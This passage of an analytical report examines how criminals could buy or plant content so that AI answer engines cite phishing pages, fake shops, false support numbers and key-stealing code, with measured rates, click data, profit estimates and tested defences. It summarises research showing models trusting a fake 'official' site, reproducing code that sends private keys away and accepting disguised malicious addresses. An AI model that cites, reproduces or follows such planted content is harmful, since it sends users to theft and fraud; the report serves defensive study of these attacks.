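A criminal might not find it hard to hire a vendor. The one that Tang and colleagues used accepted an order from a company that didn't exist. Criminals could also use the engines to find vendors. When the researchers asked which GEO vendors were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one that advertised through the network. A single theft like the $2,500 that a developer lost after running ChatGPT's code would pay for the cheapest subscription in China Media Project's price range several times over.

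The two articles were harmless, however, and a vendor might refuse to publish a link to malware. An agency with paying clients has something to lose if a platform investigates its accounts. But it abandons many accounts after a season or two anyway, so losing a few may not worry it much.

The service would also suit some crimes better than others. A vendor mainly sells the mention of a name in an answer. For a false support line, the criminal would only need to add a phone number. A fake copy of FanGauge is harder to promote this way, because the engine would have to give the criminal's web address rather than the developer's. An invented utility would avoid that problem, because if nobody else uses the name, anyone who searches for it will find only the criminal's pages. Fake antivirus sellers could do the same with a made-up product, and antivirus software was one of the easier topics to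 manipulate in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

All of this shows that criminals could buy places in AI answers, but the evidence that they do is much weaker. Recorded Future's *How Threat Actors Are Rizzing Up Your AI for Profit* lists services supposedly for sale on underground markets, including 1,000 articles written for AI retrieval for $500 and tests of whether a page appears in chatbot answers. At 50 cents each, the articles would cost much less than the $2 to $4 that Thomas and colleagues recorded a decade earlier, but the lower price is believable now that a language model can write them.

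But Recorded Future, a security company, doesn't name a market or a seller, or reproduce an advertisement. Most of its article is a forecast of what criminals will do. The company also says that criminals are already exploiting the way language models search the web, but it doesn't describe a case in which one paid for generative engine optimization (GEO). Even a genuine advertisement would show only that someone was offering the service.

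Evidence of a purchase might not appear on a criminal forum. A scammer could register an ordinary-looking company and order articles from a commercial agency, as Tang and colleagues did. The agency might never find out what its client was selling.

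## How often do AI answers carry malicious links, and is that enough to pay?

Criminals benefit from placing a link in an AI answer only if enough people see it and click on it. Measurements of how often malicious links appear range from 0.2% to almost half, mostly because researchers counted different things and asked different questions.

### Asking for a login page

Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports the test closest to an ordinary customer's experience. In June 2026, the security company asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity plain questions about the login pages of several of the world's largest banks and retail brands, such as how to get into an account with a particular brand online. The engines gave 2,905 responses containing 20,706 links. A malicious link appeared in 1.7% of the responses, and 0.28% of the links were malicious.

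Those percentages amount to about 49 responses and 58 links. The average response had seven links, and an affected response usually had only one malicious link. In one Copilot answer, the first link was a phishing page imitating the login page of the American bank Wells Fargo.

The estimate rests on only 49 cases. If every response were independent, that count would be consistent with a true rate of about 1.2% to 2.2%. The real uncertainty is larger, because one phishing page that ranked well could account for several of the 49. Netcraft doesn't publish the number of brands or explain how it decided that a link was malicious. It names Perplexity as the worst of the four engines but gives no figure for any of them.

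Netcraft also sells a service that finds and removes sites impersonating brands, so it gains if brands worry about this. That is a good reason to want an independent measurement and to be careful with the company's explanation that criminals are using GEO. The article doesn't trace how any of the 58 links got into an answer, and a phishing page that ranked well in an index would have produced the same result.

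A year earlier, Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reported that 34% of the domains GPT-4.1 models suggested for logging in to 50 brands didn't belong to the brand. The wrong domains were either unused or owned by unrelated but legitimate businesses. None was malicious at the time, so the result would have been zero by the standard of the 2026 test.

The 34% figure from 2025 and the 1.7% figure from 2026 don't show whether the danger rose or fell, because the 2025 test covered models that answered from memory and the 2026 test covered engines that searched the web. Netcraft had already seen one malicious link from a live engine in 2025. When someone told Perplexity that their Wells Fargo bookmark wasn't working and asked for the address, the top link was a fake login page on Google's free website builder.

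### Starting from the malicious page

Luo and colleagues instead started with web addresses from three public lists of phishing and malware sites. They discarded those that no longer worked or that they couldn't confirm as harmful, and picked 100 at random from the remaining 325. They used GPT-4o to generate five keywords for each page from its title and headings. For a page about MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, the keywords included the wallet's name, "blockchain apps" and "recovery mode". They then gave each list of keywords to seven answer engines.

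They report that 47% of the responses were risky, though the counts they publish for each engine add up to 48%. That total covers three quite different outcomes:

- In 14% of responses, the malicious site appeared only in the full list of sources, which most users never open.
- In 10%, the engine cited the site but warned about it or pointed out the real one.
- In 24%, the engine cited the site with no warning.

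The last figure varied a lot, from 10% for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, to 41% for Grok. ChatGPT was at 12%.

The researchers also had GPT-4o turn the keywords into ordinary questions. Across all seven engines, this hardly changed the share of queries for which an engine cited a malicious site without warning, though the researchers conclude that questions are generally safer. The share fell to 5% for ChatGPT and from 26% to 18% for Perplexity, but it rose by eight percentage points each for Doubao and Kimi, another Chinese engine.

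These percentages say little about an ordinary user's risk, because every query was written to fit a malicious page that was already online. They show how well an engine copes once such a page exists and matches the question. Most questions don't have one. The two kinds of measurement are related like this:

share of answers with a malicious link = share of questions that a live malicious page fits × chance that the engine cites it

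In Luo and colleagues' test, the engines cited the malicious site 34% of the time, with or without a warning. If that rate also held for Netcraft's questions, a malicious page would need to fit only one question in twenty for 1.7% of answers to be affected (0.05 × 0.34). The engines and dates differed, so one in twenty is only a guess, but the calculation shows that both results can be right.

Luo and colleagues also tested what happens when a user asks an engine about a specific address. They used malicious addresses that the same engine had earlier listed as sources but not cited. Grok now cited 40 of 57 without a warning, and ChatGPT cited 18 of 53. Someone who pastes in a suspicious link to check it may therefore get an uncritical summary of the scammer's own text.

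### Fake shops and smaller brands

In the newest test, from November 2026, a company called Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy around 151 brands, whether the brands shipped abroad and what their regional websites were. According to Antipov's *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (2026), Podqi examined 6,795 answers. Landymore reports that Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%.

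"Risky" is a broader category than "malicious". It includes shops that sell knockoffs, which do send buyers a product. The questions also made mistakes more likely. If a brand has no Australian website, any site an engine finds when looking for one will belong to someone else.

Of the answers that showed a risky shop, 57% recommended buying from it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away. If Podqi asked each engine the same number of questions, about 5% of all answers recommended a risky shop.

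Landymore reports that smaller brands fared worse. Netcraft had found the same pattern in 2025, when models gave wrong addresses more often for credit unions and regional banks than for global banks. This was probably because the training text rarely mentioned the smaller institutions. An engine that searches the web has a similar problem, because few independent pages show which site really belongs to a small company.

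Luo and colleagues tested an extreme version of this. They built an "official" website about an imaginary species, and about three weeks later a fake one that called itself the only reliable source and told readers to distrust the first. They then asked Perplexity about the species, using each of eight language models. Every model treated the fake site as authentic, and six took nothing from the original. Neither site had a reputation, and nobody else had written about the subject, so a real company would be better protected, but a hobbyist's site like FanGauge's might not be much safer.

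The tests differ in so many ways that it helps to see them together:

| Test | Questions | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netcraft, 2025 | Login pages of 50 brands, no web search | Domains the brand didn't own | 34% of domains, none of them malicious |
| Luo and colleagues | Keywords taken from 100 malicious pages | Answers that cited a malicious site | 34% of answers, 24% without a warning |
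| Netcraft, 2026 | Login pages of large banks and retailers | Answers with a malicious link | 1.7% of answers |
| Podqi, 2026 | Where to buy about 151 brands | Answers with a risky shop | 4% to 15% of answers |

When someone asks how to log in to a large bank, the best available estimate is that 1.7% of answers contain a malicious link. A person who asked one such question a month would get one of these answers about once every five years. The risk is probably several times higher for someone shopping for a little-known brand. None of these tests included questions about where to download software, so there is no good figure for the person looking for FanGauge.

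### Are AI answers worse than ordinary results?

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides a comparison for the 1.7% rate. The study ran the same 55,936 queries on six answer engines and on ordinary Google and Bing. The queries came from trending topics collected from Google and X in July and August 2025, related questions suggested by Google, and some contentious questions from Quora. The study counted a linked domain as unsafe if at least two security companies had flagged it on VirusTotal.

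| System | Unsafe share of linked domains |
|---|---|
| Google | 0.23% |
| Perplexity | 0.23% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.25% |
| Gemini | 0.26% |
| ChatGPT | 0.32% |
| Copilot | 0.34% |
| Grok | 0.34% |
| Bing | 0.42% |

All six answer engines had malicious-link rates level with Google's or between Google's and Bing's. Link for link, they were therefore neither noticeably more dangerous nor safer than the searches people were already doing. This is a little disappointing, since an engine that picks a handful of pages has more opportunity to leave out the bad ones.

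AI answers also linked to fewer different domains, 3.4 on average compared with 7.3 for a page of ordinary results. If the unsafe domains were spread evenly, roughly 1% of AI answers would have contained one, compared with 1.7% of Google's results pages and 3% of Bing's. Zhang, Ye and colleagues don't publish these shares, and the number of domains varied widely (82% of Grok's responses cited nothing). But having fewer links probably made an AI answer somewhat less likely to contain an unsafe one.

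Netcraft's 0.28% falls in the middle of this study's range partly by luck, so the study does little to confirm it. Most of the study's queries were about entertainment, sport and society, where an unsafe domain might be a pirate streaming site, and few were about logging in to a bank. VirusTotal can also miss a phishing site that went up yesterday, or flag a respectable site that someone hacked last year. Perplexity was among the safest engines in this study but the worst in both of the brand tests, so an engine can do well on one kind of question and badly on another.

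Answer engines kept out 99.78% of ordinary search spam in Chen and colleagues' test, but that figure covers only one known page per query, so it doesn't contradict any of this.

### How often do people click?

Most people who see a malicious link in an answer will never open it. For Google's AI Overviews, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. It followed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in only about 1% of their visits to pages with one.

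This figure may be slightly low. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, an earlier account of the same data, explains that the researchers repeated everyone's searches in April to see which sources the Overviews cited. Some people will have seen different sources in March. The researchers also checked only the first three links in each Overview.

People also clicked on ordinary results less often when a page had an AI Overview, in 8% of visits compared with 15% for pages without one. The searches themselves differed, since longer queries and questions are more likely to produce an Overview, but a significant difference remained after Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for this. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a randomised field experiment in which Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, so Overviews probably cause much of the drop.

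AI Overviews hurt criminals who rely on ordinary search poisoning. A doorway page ranked fourth on Google loses visitors when an Overview appears above it, and being cited in the Overview would probably not bring them all back.

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) uses browsing records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025 to compare ChatGPT with Google. It found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to at least one visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Almost three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a link from it during those ten months.

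Part of the gap is because many ChatGPT sessions involve no search, and so usually offer no links. MediaPost, reporting on a study by the marketing software company Semrush, says the share of ChatGPT sessions with search switched on ranged from 15% to 66%, depending on the month. If every click came from a session with a search, the 5.4% would become 8% when 66% of sessions had search on, and 36% when only 15% did. At 36%, ChatGPT's users would be as willing to click as Google's, so the comparison is less settled than it looks from the two headline figures.

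Shi and colleagues couldn't read people's questions but could see which other sites they visited within 15 minutes of a session. ChatGPT sessions led to an outside visit 13.6% of the time among people mostly browsing sites for software developers, and 9.5% of the time among those browsing brands' online shops. Criminals would most like to reach these two groups. The monthly average for outside visits rose from 2.6% at the start to a peak of 6.7%. The records don't include phones or anything after July 2025.

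All these rates count clicks on any link, but a criminal needs a click on a particular one. In Netcraft's test, about a sixth of the links in an affected answer were malicious. If people chose among the links at random, a 5.4% chance of clicking any link would mean a 0.9% chance of clicking a malicious one. The only figure for a single page is close to that. According to EMARKETER's *Gemini 3 challenges OpenAI as ChatGPT traffic to publishers drops*, leaked OpenAI data showed that one publisher's page appeared 610,775 times in ChatGPT and got 4,238 clicks, or 0.69%. That figure covers only one page and reached EMARKETER third-hand.

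With these rates, we can make a rough comparison between ChatGPT and Google. If people click on unsafe links as readily as on any others, the number of visits per million uses depends on how often people click at all and on the unsafe share of the links:

ChatGPT: 1,000,000 × 5.4% × 0.32% ≈ 170

Google: 1,000,000 × 31.1% × 0.23% ≈ 720

In 2025, a million ChatGPT sessions probably sent about a quarter as many visitors to unsafe sites as a million Google queries did. This estimate assumes that people click at random, but they favour the first result, and an unsafe site may rarely be first. Still, it suggests that ordinary search was the better source of victims, even before allowing for Google's much larger volume.

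### What a million questions might earn

In the formula for a criminal's profit, V was the number of visits to the landing site. For AI answers, it can be broken down further:

V = N × a × s

N is the number of questions people ask, a is the share of answers that contain a malicious link, and s is the share of those answers in which the user clicks that link.

Suppose, for illustration, that people ask a million questions and 1.7% of the answers contain a malicious link. If 1% of the people who see those 17,000 answers click the link, the criminals get 170 visits. At the fake Chanel store's rate of one sale per 151 visits, that is about 1.1 sales. With the $230 margin per sale from the handbag figures, a million questions would earn them roughly $260 before commissions, shipping and card fees.

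The click rate and the value of a visit could each easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A 1% click rate is reasonable for someone who asks a general question and happens to see a link, but a person who asks where to log in has to leave the chat to do it and will probably click on something. The value of a visit depends on the crime. For stolen bank logins, if one visitor in twenty types in their details and the criminal clears an average of $200 per login (banks stop many of the transfers), a visit is worth $10, compared with about $1.50 for handbags. The one-in-twenty rate and the $200 are invented for this example.

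| Share who click on the bad link | Visits | Earnings from handbags | Earnings from bank logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 17 | $26 | $170 |
| 1% | 170 | $260 | $1,700 |
| 5% | 850 | $1,300 | $8,500 |
| 20% | 3,400 | $5,200 | $34,000 |

Whether any of this is worth the trouble depends on what the criminal has to spend. Someone whose fake shop already ranks in ordinary search spends nothing extra when a chatbot links to it, so even $26 is a gain. Someone who sets out to get into AI answers has to recover the cost. The cheapest GEO subscription in China Media Project's report was about $520 for three months. The number of questions needed to pay for it is:

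N = $520 / (a × s × value of a visit)

If a is 1.7% and s is 1%, a handbag seller would need people to ask 2 million questions in those three months, and a thief seeking bank logins would need about 300,000. If 20% of people clicked, the figures would be about 100,000 and 15,000. A large bank's customers might well ask that many questions, but FanGauge's users never would. A criminal would therefore have to imitate many small programs at once, as the operators of the fake HWMonitor sites did, or appear in a much larger share of the answers about each one.

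At these rates, AI answers are a useful extra source of visitors for almost any scam, but a counterfeit shop would struggle to survive on them alone. But theft can pay with very few victims. Netcraft describes a criminal who promoted a fake interface to the Solana cryptocurrency network with tutorials, forum answers and dozens of GitHub projects, apparently hoping that AI coding assistants would pick it up. The company found at least five people who had copied the code into their own public projects, some of which showed signs of AI assistance. It doesn't report what they lost. If each had lost $2,500, like the developer who ran ChatGPT's code, the criminal would have made $12,500.

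### What could move the numbers

The illustration gives all the earnings to one criminal, but the 1.7% includes malicious links from every criminal Netcraft found, so ten equally successful criminals would each earn a tenth of the total. In practice, a few probably get most of the visitors. In Zhang, Ye and colleagues' data, the top 10% of unsafe domains accounted for 59% of appearances, and one domain appeared 137 times. Different systems also tended to return the same unsafe domains for the same query, so a page that succeeds in one engine has a good chance in others.

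The number of citations criminals can compete for depends on the engine. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) counted 2.0 cited pages per ChatGPT answer and 10.1 per Gemini answer. On ChatGPT, 64% of the citations went to the websites of the companies in question, which leaves on average less than one per answer for anyone else. More citations don't necessarily mean more danger, though, since Podqi found risky shops in half as many Gemini answers as ChatGPT answers.

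Answers also change from one attempt to the next. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) studied versions 5.2 to 5.5 and found that ChatGPT was more likely to cite pages it retrieved more often across repeated runs. Because of this variation, a criminal can't guarantee that a link will appear and can't easily check whether it does, but the variation doesn't reduce the average number of people who see the link.

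People's trust in AI answers probably helps criminals. Which?, the British consumer organisation, reports that about half of people use AI to search online, and its survey found that one in six always or often rely on it for financial advice. Zhang, Ye and colleagues cite research showing that citations made people trust an answer more, and other work showing that the number of citations swayed users even when the sources didn't support the text. An answer can therefore make a fake shop more convincing by listing it among several genuine pages.

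But none of these studies measured what visitors do after they click, and higher trust would have to lead to more sales at that stage to bring in more money. If an engine's recommendation made visitors twice as likely to buy, one sale per 151 visits would become one per 76, and every figure in the handbag column would double. That is plausible, particularly for someone who has asked which site is official and believes they've already checked. But the effect could also be small, because people who search Google for a brand and the word "buy" have made up their minds too, and the fake Chanel store's conversion rate already reflects visitors like them.

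Scammers who plant false support numbers don't need clicks, so the relevant figure for them is the share of people who call, not the 1% who open a cited source. Someone who has just asked for an airline's phone number is very likely to call. If 1.7% of the answers to a million such questions gave a false number and half of the people who saw one called it, the scammers would get 8,500 calls, compared with 170 visits at the 1% rate. Nobody has published how often AI answers give false phone numbers or what share of people call them.

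## What can the companies that run answer engines do?

A search engine leaves its user to choose among the results, but an answer engine makes most of that choice itself, so the company that runs it has several chances to stop a malicious link. It can remove the linked page from its index, rank it lower, detect manipulated text when the model reads it, or check the link just before the answer appears. The defences that researchers have tested work best against text written to persuade a model, and are much weaker against a fake login page or download, which can copy its text from the real one.

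### Deleting a page from the index

A few companies supply most of the search results behind these answers. Copilot uses Microsoft's Bing, ChatGPT probably gets many of its results from Bing too, and Google's AI products presumably rely on Google's own index. If Microsoft removes a fake FanGauge page from Bing, the page should disappear from Copilot's answers and many of ChatGPT's. But OpenAI and Perplexity also have their own indexes, which could still include the page.

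Sharing lists of deleted pages would close some of that gap. In the comparison by Zhang, Ye and colleagues, different systems tended to return the same unsafe domains for the same query, so one company's discoveries would often help the others.

Deleting a page may also take time to affect an engine's answers. Luo and colleagues found that some engines refused to open pages they had just listed as sources, even though the pages were still online. The researchers infer that the engines were working from stored copies, which could remain in use after the originals are deleted. Archived copies also kept false support numbers available to answer engines after the original posts were deleted.

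Google's definition of spam now explicitly includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), this clarification of 15 May 2026 added no new rules. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that Google may act against sites that use spam tactics to get into AI answers. The wording is limited to Google Search, so it's unclear whether it applies to the separate Gemini app.

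The rule still depends on Google finding the pages. In 2013 and 2014, Google's warning labels appeared on only 2.5% of poisoned search results for luxury goods, and there seems to be no comparable figure for AI answers. Criminals can also replace a lost doorway page as cheaply as before.

Poor search results don't always lead to a poor answer. In Luo and colleagues' test, ChatGPT retrieved about three malicious addresses per query but cited only 13% of them. Perplexity retrieved fewer but cited 71% of them. Some engines could therefore reduce the danger a lot by citing fewer of the malicious addresses they retrieve, without changing their index.

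### Counting copies as one source

Someone who plants the same claim on fifty sites hopes an engine will treat them as independent sources. Tang and colleagues recommend that engines merge copies and pages with near-identical titles before the model writes its answer. They also suggest judging a page partly by the history of the account that published it, since a respectable platform may host articles it has never reviewed.

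They didn't test these recommendations, but their bicycle example suggests how much merging could matter. Wenxin's answers about road bikes had 98 references, and 51 had the client's name or its "one king and four queens" hierarchy in the title. If Wenxin had counted those 51 as one source, their share of the references would have fallen from 52% to about 2%. Merging all of them would be too aggressive in practice, because some may have been honest coverage of the brand.

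Matching titles alone would miss most of the network, because only 14% of the placements the researchers compared had a nearly identical title on another account. Assessing whole accounts could catch more, since 116 high-volume accounts, 5.8% of those analysed, carried 27.5% of the placements.

Merging pages by mistake does little harm. If thirty newspapers print the same news agency report, an engine that counts it once can still cite it. An engine can therefore merge pages on weaker evidence than it would need to delete them.

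Agencies would probably respond by having a language model vary each article. An account's history is harder to fake, but some agencies already use old accounts. Tang and colleagues found 250 accounts that were registered under an earlier Bilibili system but first posted in 2024 or later, and 69 that had started posting again after a gap of at least a year.

Merging also doesn't help much with false support numbers. An airline's real number appears on many unrelated sites, just as a planted one does, so repetition can't show which is genuine.

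### Letting the pages outvote a bad one

An engine can also compare what the pages say. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, describe a way to do this:

1. The model answers the user's question once for each retrieved page, using only that page.
2. A smaller model compares every pair of answers and marks those that contradict each other.
3. The system keeps the largest group of pages with no contradictions among them. If two groups are the same size, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages.
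4. The model writes the final answer from that group.

In one test, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini ten pages for each question about current events. Without the defence, it answered 77% of the questions correctly, but only 49% when the researchers planted a malicious instruction in the top page. With the defence, it answered 76% correctly without the attack and 70% with it.

Shen and colleagues also prove that the chance of keeping a malicious page approaches zero as the number of pages grows. The proof assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the pages (two out of ten, for example) and that the comparing model rarely makes mistakes. The operators of the fake HWMonitor sites had about 25 domains for each program, so they might well control more than a fifth of the pages for a little-known utility.

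Merging related pages before counting votes would help here. Suppose six of ten pages belong to one campaign and the other four are independent. The campaign wins a simple vote by six to four, but loses by four to one if the engine recognises its six pages as one source.

However, the method may not suit questions about downloads. If one page gives the developer's site as the place to download FanGauge and another gives a different address, the comparing model might not flag a contradiction, because many programs have several download sites. The method also adds cost and delay, since an answer based on ten pages needs ten extra model calls and up to 45 comparisons.

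### Detecting text written to persuade a model

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, try to recognise the manipulated page from its text. A language model scores each page from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, signs of popularity, urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. The system then calculates:

score = the larger of (weighted average of the five) and (0.5 + 0.6 × (m − 0.65))

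Here m is the highest of the five device scores, and the second part applies only if m is at least 0.65. The system flags any page that scores 0.55 or more and moves it to the bottom of the list. The second part is 0.53 when m is 0.7 and 0.59 when m is 0.8, so one device used forcefully is enough to get a page flagged. The company can tell the page's owner which device it was.

The researchers tested this mainly on product listings, using the attack method that had moved Amazon's last-placed items to first place in Jin and colleagues' experiments. The defence detected 90% of attacks that imitated a shopper's reasoning and 96% of those that imitated reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had pushed an item into the top three.

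On ordinary web pages, detection fell to 50% for the reasoning attacks and 77% for the reviews. This part of the test had only 96 queries, but it's the most relevant to answer engines. The system also missed nearly all the keyword stuffing and invented statistics. Some attacks it missed still worked. Listing every conceivable use for a product improved its rank in 17.5% of queries, and the system flagged that text less than 1% of the time.

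An attacker could shorten the persuasion or make it subtler, but the attack would then work less often. When Yu and colleagues cut the attacks to the length of an honest description, the attacks reached the top three in 17.5–19% of cases instead of 51%. Many of these weaker attacks escaped detection, though.

Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, defend both the ranking stage and the answering stage. They trained a ranking model to prefer an original page to a version rewritten for answer engines, then gave the answering model written lessons about which sources to rely on. The training used only 36 examples from three GEO methods. The test used 616 examples from seven methods, four of which were not in the training.

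Five models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, used the rewritten page in 50.3% of their answers without a defence and in 6.2% with both parts of the defence. The full defence didn't make the answers noticeably worse. Telling the models to be wary of manipulated sources only reduced the figure from 50.3% to 47.0%, so a company probably can't solve this by adding a sentence to the model's prompt.

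But 6.2% may be too low. Each test started with ten pages and passed five to the model, so an average page would reach the model half the time without rewriting. The rewritten pages also kept the facts of the originals. This defence almost removes such pages from the answers, whereas cancelling the benefit of rewriting would only return them to their original visibility. If FanGauge's developer used one of these GEO tools to tidy up an honest page, the engine might stop citing it.

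By contrast, Yu and colleagues' system flagged only 1.7% of pages that someone had rewritten to be clearer or more fluent. The two groups disagree about what counts as manipulation, and a company running an answer engine would have to choose between their definitions. Li and colleagues say that the difference between optimization and manipulation is intent, which a ranking model can't detect.

Neither system is much use against a fake FanGauge page that copies the developer's own words. The text would contain no unusual persuasion or sign of rewriting, because only the download link is false. These defences work better against paid promotion and invented products than against impersonation.

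### Checking links before they appear

Luo and colleagues built a filter that checks the finished answer. It uses a language model to look for dangerous content, runs each link through a detector, and adds warnings or safer alternatives. In the first version, the detector classified each address by 15 features, such as its length and the age of the domain. The filter dealt with about 83% of high-risk answers but marked 34.42% of harmless addresses as malicious.

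Luo, Peng and colleagues later tested other detectors, including one that used GPT-4.1 to read a page's address and code. It caught 67 of 83 malicious addresses and wrongly flagged 13 of 121 harmless ones. The filter using it fixed 36 of 46 risky answers. A filter that judged addresses by their features fixed all 46 but wrongly flagged 83 of the 121 harmless addresses. *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, the published version of the study, describes the loss of about 10.7% of available information as minor, a figure that matches the GPT-4.1 detector's 13 false alarms among 121 harmless addresses.

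It looks less minor when malicious links are rare. In Luo and colleagues' test, 41% of the addresses were malicious, but in Netcraft's 2026 test of login questions, only 0.28% were. At that rate, 100,000 links would include 280 malicious ones and 99,720 harmless ones:

| Filter | Malicious links caught | Harmless links flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | About 230 | About 34,300 | 0.7% |
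| Later version, address features | 280 | About 68,400 | 0.4% |
| Later version, GPT-4.1 reads the page | About 230 | About 10,700 | 2% |

The first row is a rough estimate because the 83% describes answers, not links. Even with the best detector, about 98% of the warnings would be wrong, so people would soon learn to ignore them. Answers in Netcraft's test had an average of seven links. If errors were independent, 55% of completely harmless answers with that many links would carry at least one false warning.

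The best detector would need to cut its false alarm rate from 10.7% to about 0.23% for half of its warnings to be right. Its false alarm rate may be lower in ordinary use, because the harmless addresses in the test came from answers to questions built around malicious pages, and ordinary links to well-known sites should be easier to recognize as harmless.

An engine could also use the detector only to choose which links get a slower check, such as opening the page in a real browser. About 11% of links would need this check. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless links it examined and caught all the malicious ones, about two-thirds of the final warnings would be right.

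Criminals can get around the detectors, though. Cloaking can hide the harmful page from a detector that reads its code, and buying an expired domain defeats a detector that relies on the domain's age. Luo and colleagues removed hacked sites from their data when the main domain was harmless, so their results are little evidence of how well detectors would catch a doorway page planted on a dentist's website.

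A filter should also check addresses inside generated code. Luo and colleagues published instructions for an imaginary cryptocurrency platform, with sample code that would send the user's private key to the platform's server. They then asked Perplexity about the platform, using eight models. All eight reproduced the code, with instructions for where to put the key.

Asking a model whether a web address looks safe isn't reliable. In *MalURLBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) took the domains of real malicious sites and added reassuring words to the rest of the address, such as a claim to be a popular food delivery service. They told 12 models to watch for attacks, and the models still accepted between 32.9% and 99.9% of the addresses.

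These rates apply to a determined attacker, because the researchers had improved the disguises that worked badly. The model with the lowest rate, GPT-3.5-turbo, had accepted about 14% before the improvements. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

Kong and colleagues then trained a small model on 280 labelled addresses to act as a filter. Before training, the model accepted 99% of the disguised addresses about online customer service. Afterwards it accepted almost none of these, but it still accepted 61% of those about music recommendations. An attacker could keep trying different wordings at almost no cost until one passed.

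### Keeping a list of official addresses

An engine could keep a list of good links and support numbers instead of trying to recognise every bad one. When someone asks for a login page, a download or a support number, it would look up the company and give only details from the list. If a company has no support line, as with Swiggy Instamart, the engine would say so.

The list would have to rely on evidence outside the page, because any site can call itself official. In Luo and colleagues' experiment with an imaginary species, the models accepted the fake site's claims and warned users about the original.

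Letting a model work out the right domain is also unreliable. Luo and colleagues tested PhishLLM, a detector that uses a language model to infer which brand a page belongs to and whether the domain fits. It caught 2 of the 83 malicious addresses. Roughly half of the 83 weren't phishing pages, so PhishLLM wasn't designed to catch them, but it also missed nearly all of the phishing pages.

A list would work faster than a filter because a new fake domain would never be on it, so nobody would have to find and report the fake page first. There seems to be no published measurement of how much this would reduce malicious links, but it should remove most of them for the large banks and retailers in Netcraft's test if the engine always follows the list.

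Coverage would be much worse for small companies and hobbyists. Podqi found that smaller brands already had more trouble with fake shops, and FanGauge's developer might never apply to be listed. An engine could add details from existing records, such as the website a developer gives to an app store, but many small programs would still be missing. For those, it would need to tell users that it couldn't confirm the address, and people in a hurry might download the file anyway.

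Verification would also take more work than checking that an applicant controls a domain. A website owner can easily prove control by adding a code to the site, but a criminal can do the same with a fake domain. The company running the list would have to check who the applicant is and whether they represent the brand, and repeat the check because domains lapse and change hands.

Criminals could use shell companies to apply for a place on the list, as facilitators of illegal card payments do to get merchant accounts. But getting past an identity check should take longer than registering a domain. If an engine relied on the list for every login and download, criminals who lost their place on it would need time to get another, as they do with a merchant account.

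### Shared chats and advertisements

A company that hosts shared chat pages can tell search engines not to list them, which would keep poisoned chats out of the ordinary results. However, many of the known victims probably arrived through ads, which can link to pages that no search engine lists.

The company could also limit what a shared page can do. Blocking links to outside downloads would have hindered the fake ChatGPT notice, and showing a full-page warning before any page that contains a command to paste might have protected some of the Mac users. The warning would annoy some programmers, who share commands for good reasons.

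A disclaimer isn't enough, since the fake Claude page already had one. Moving shared pages to a separate domain would at least stop them from benefiting from the reputation of the chatbot's own domain.

When a host deletes a poisoned chat, the site that supplies the malware stays online, as happened with the fake Claude page. The host could therefore do more good by also reporting the download address to browsers and search engines.

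The companies that sell search ads could stop some of these attacks before anyone reaches the page. An ad for "chatgpt" that leads to chatgpt.com looks as if OpenAI bought it, so the ad company could accept ads for that domain only from accounts OpenAI has approved. A criminal would then have to take over one of the approved accounts or advertise a less convincing address.

An assistant that shows ads beside its answers would need the same check, and probably a stricter one, because users may not distinguish a paid link from the assistant's own recommendation. Inspecting the linked site once before the ad runs wouldn't be enough, because the advertiser could change it after approval.

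### Who pays when an answer is wrong?

The person who follows a bad link, or their bank, usually bears the loss. Visa could fine a bank for the sales of a single merchant, but nothing in the cases described so far suggests that an answer engine faced a similar penalty. The company that runs the engine might lose the trust of users who realise the link came from there.

The company, however, pays for prevention. By the earlier estimate, a million login questions lead to about 170 visits to malicious sites. If a defence needs ten extra model calls per answer and each call costs a hundredth of a cent (an illustrative price), checking a million answers costs $1,000, or about $6 for each visit it could prevent. That may be a bargain for someone who would have lost $2,500, but the company would be paying for somebody else's benefit. It could save money by checking only answers about logins, downloads,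 payments and support numbers.

In response to researchers, Microsoft added protections against hidden text, but OpenAI closed the report about false support numbers because it couldn't reproduce the answer.

An answer that appears only some of the time is hard to reproduce on demand, but asking the same question many times is an easy way to detect it. If an engine gives a false number in one of every fifty answers on average, someone who asks 149 times has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, assuming the answers are independent. OpenAI could run this test much more easily than an outside researcher could.

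Measuring improvement takes more work. If 1.7% of answers are affected, a researcher would need about 2,700 answers before the change and another 2,700 after it to be reasonably sure of detecting a drop by half. Netcraft's whole 2026 test had 2,905 answers, spread over four engines.

Answers also vary between attempts. When Tang and colleagues asked the same engine the same question three times, all three answers agreed on whether to name the client in only 71% of cases. One engine limited how often they could ask, and another, Doubao, blocked access from outside mainland China. Luo and colleagues had to enter their questions and record the links by hand.

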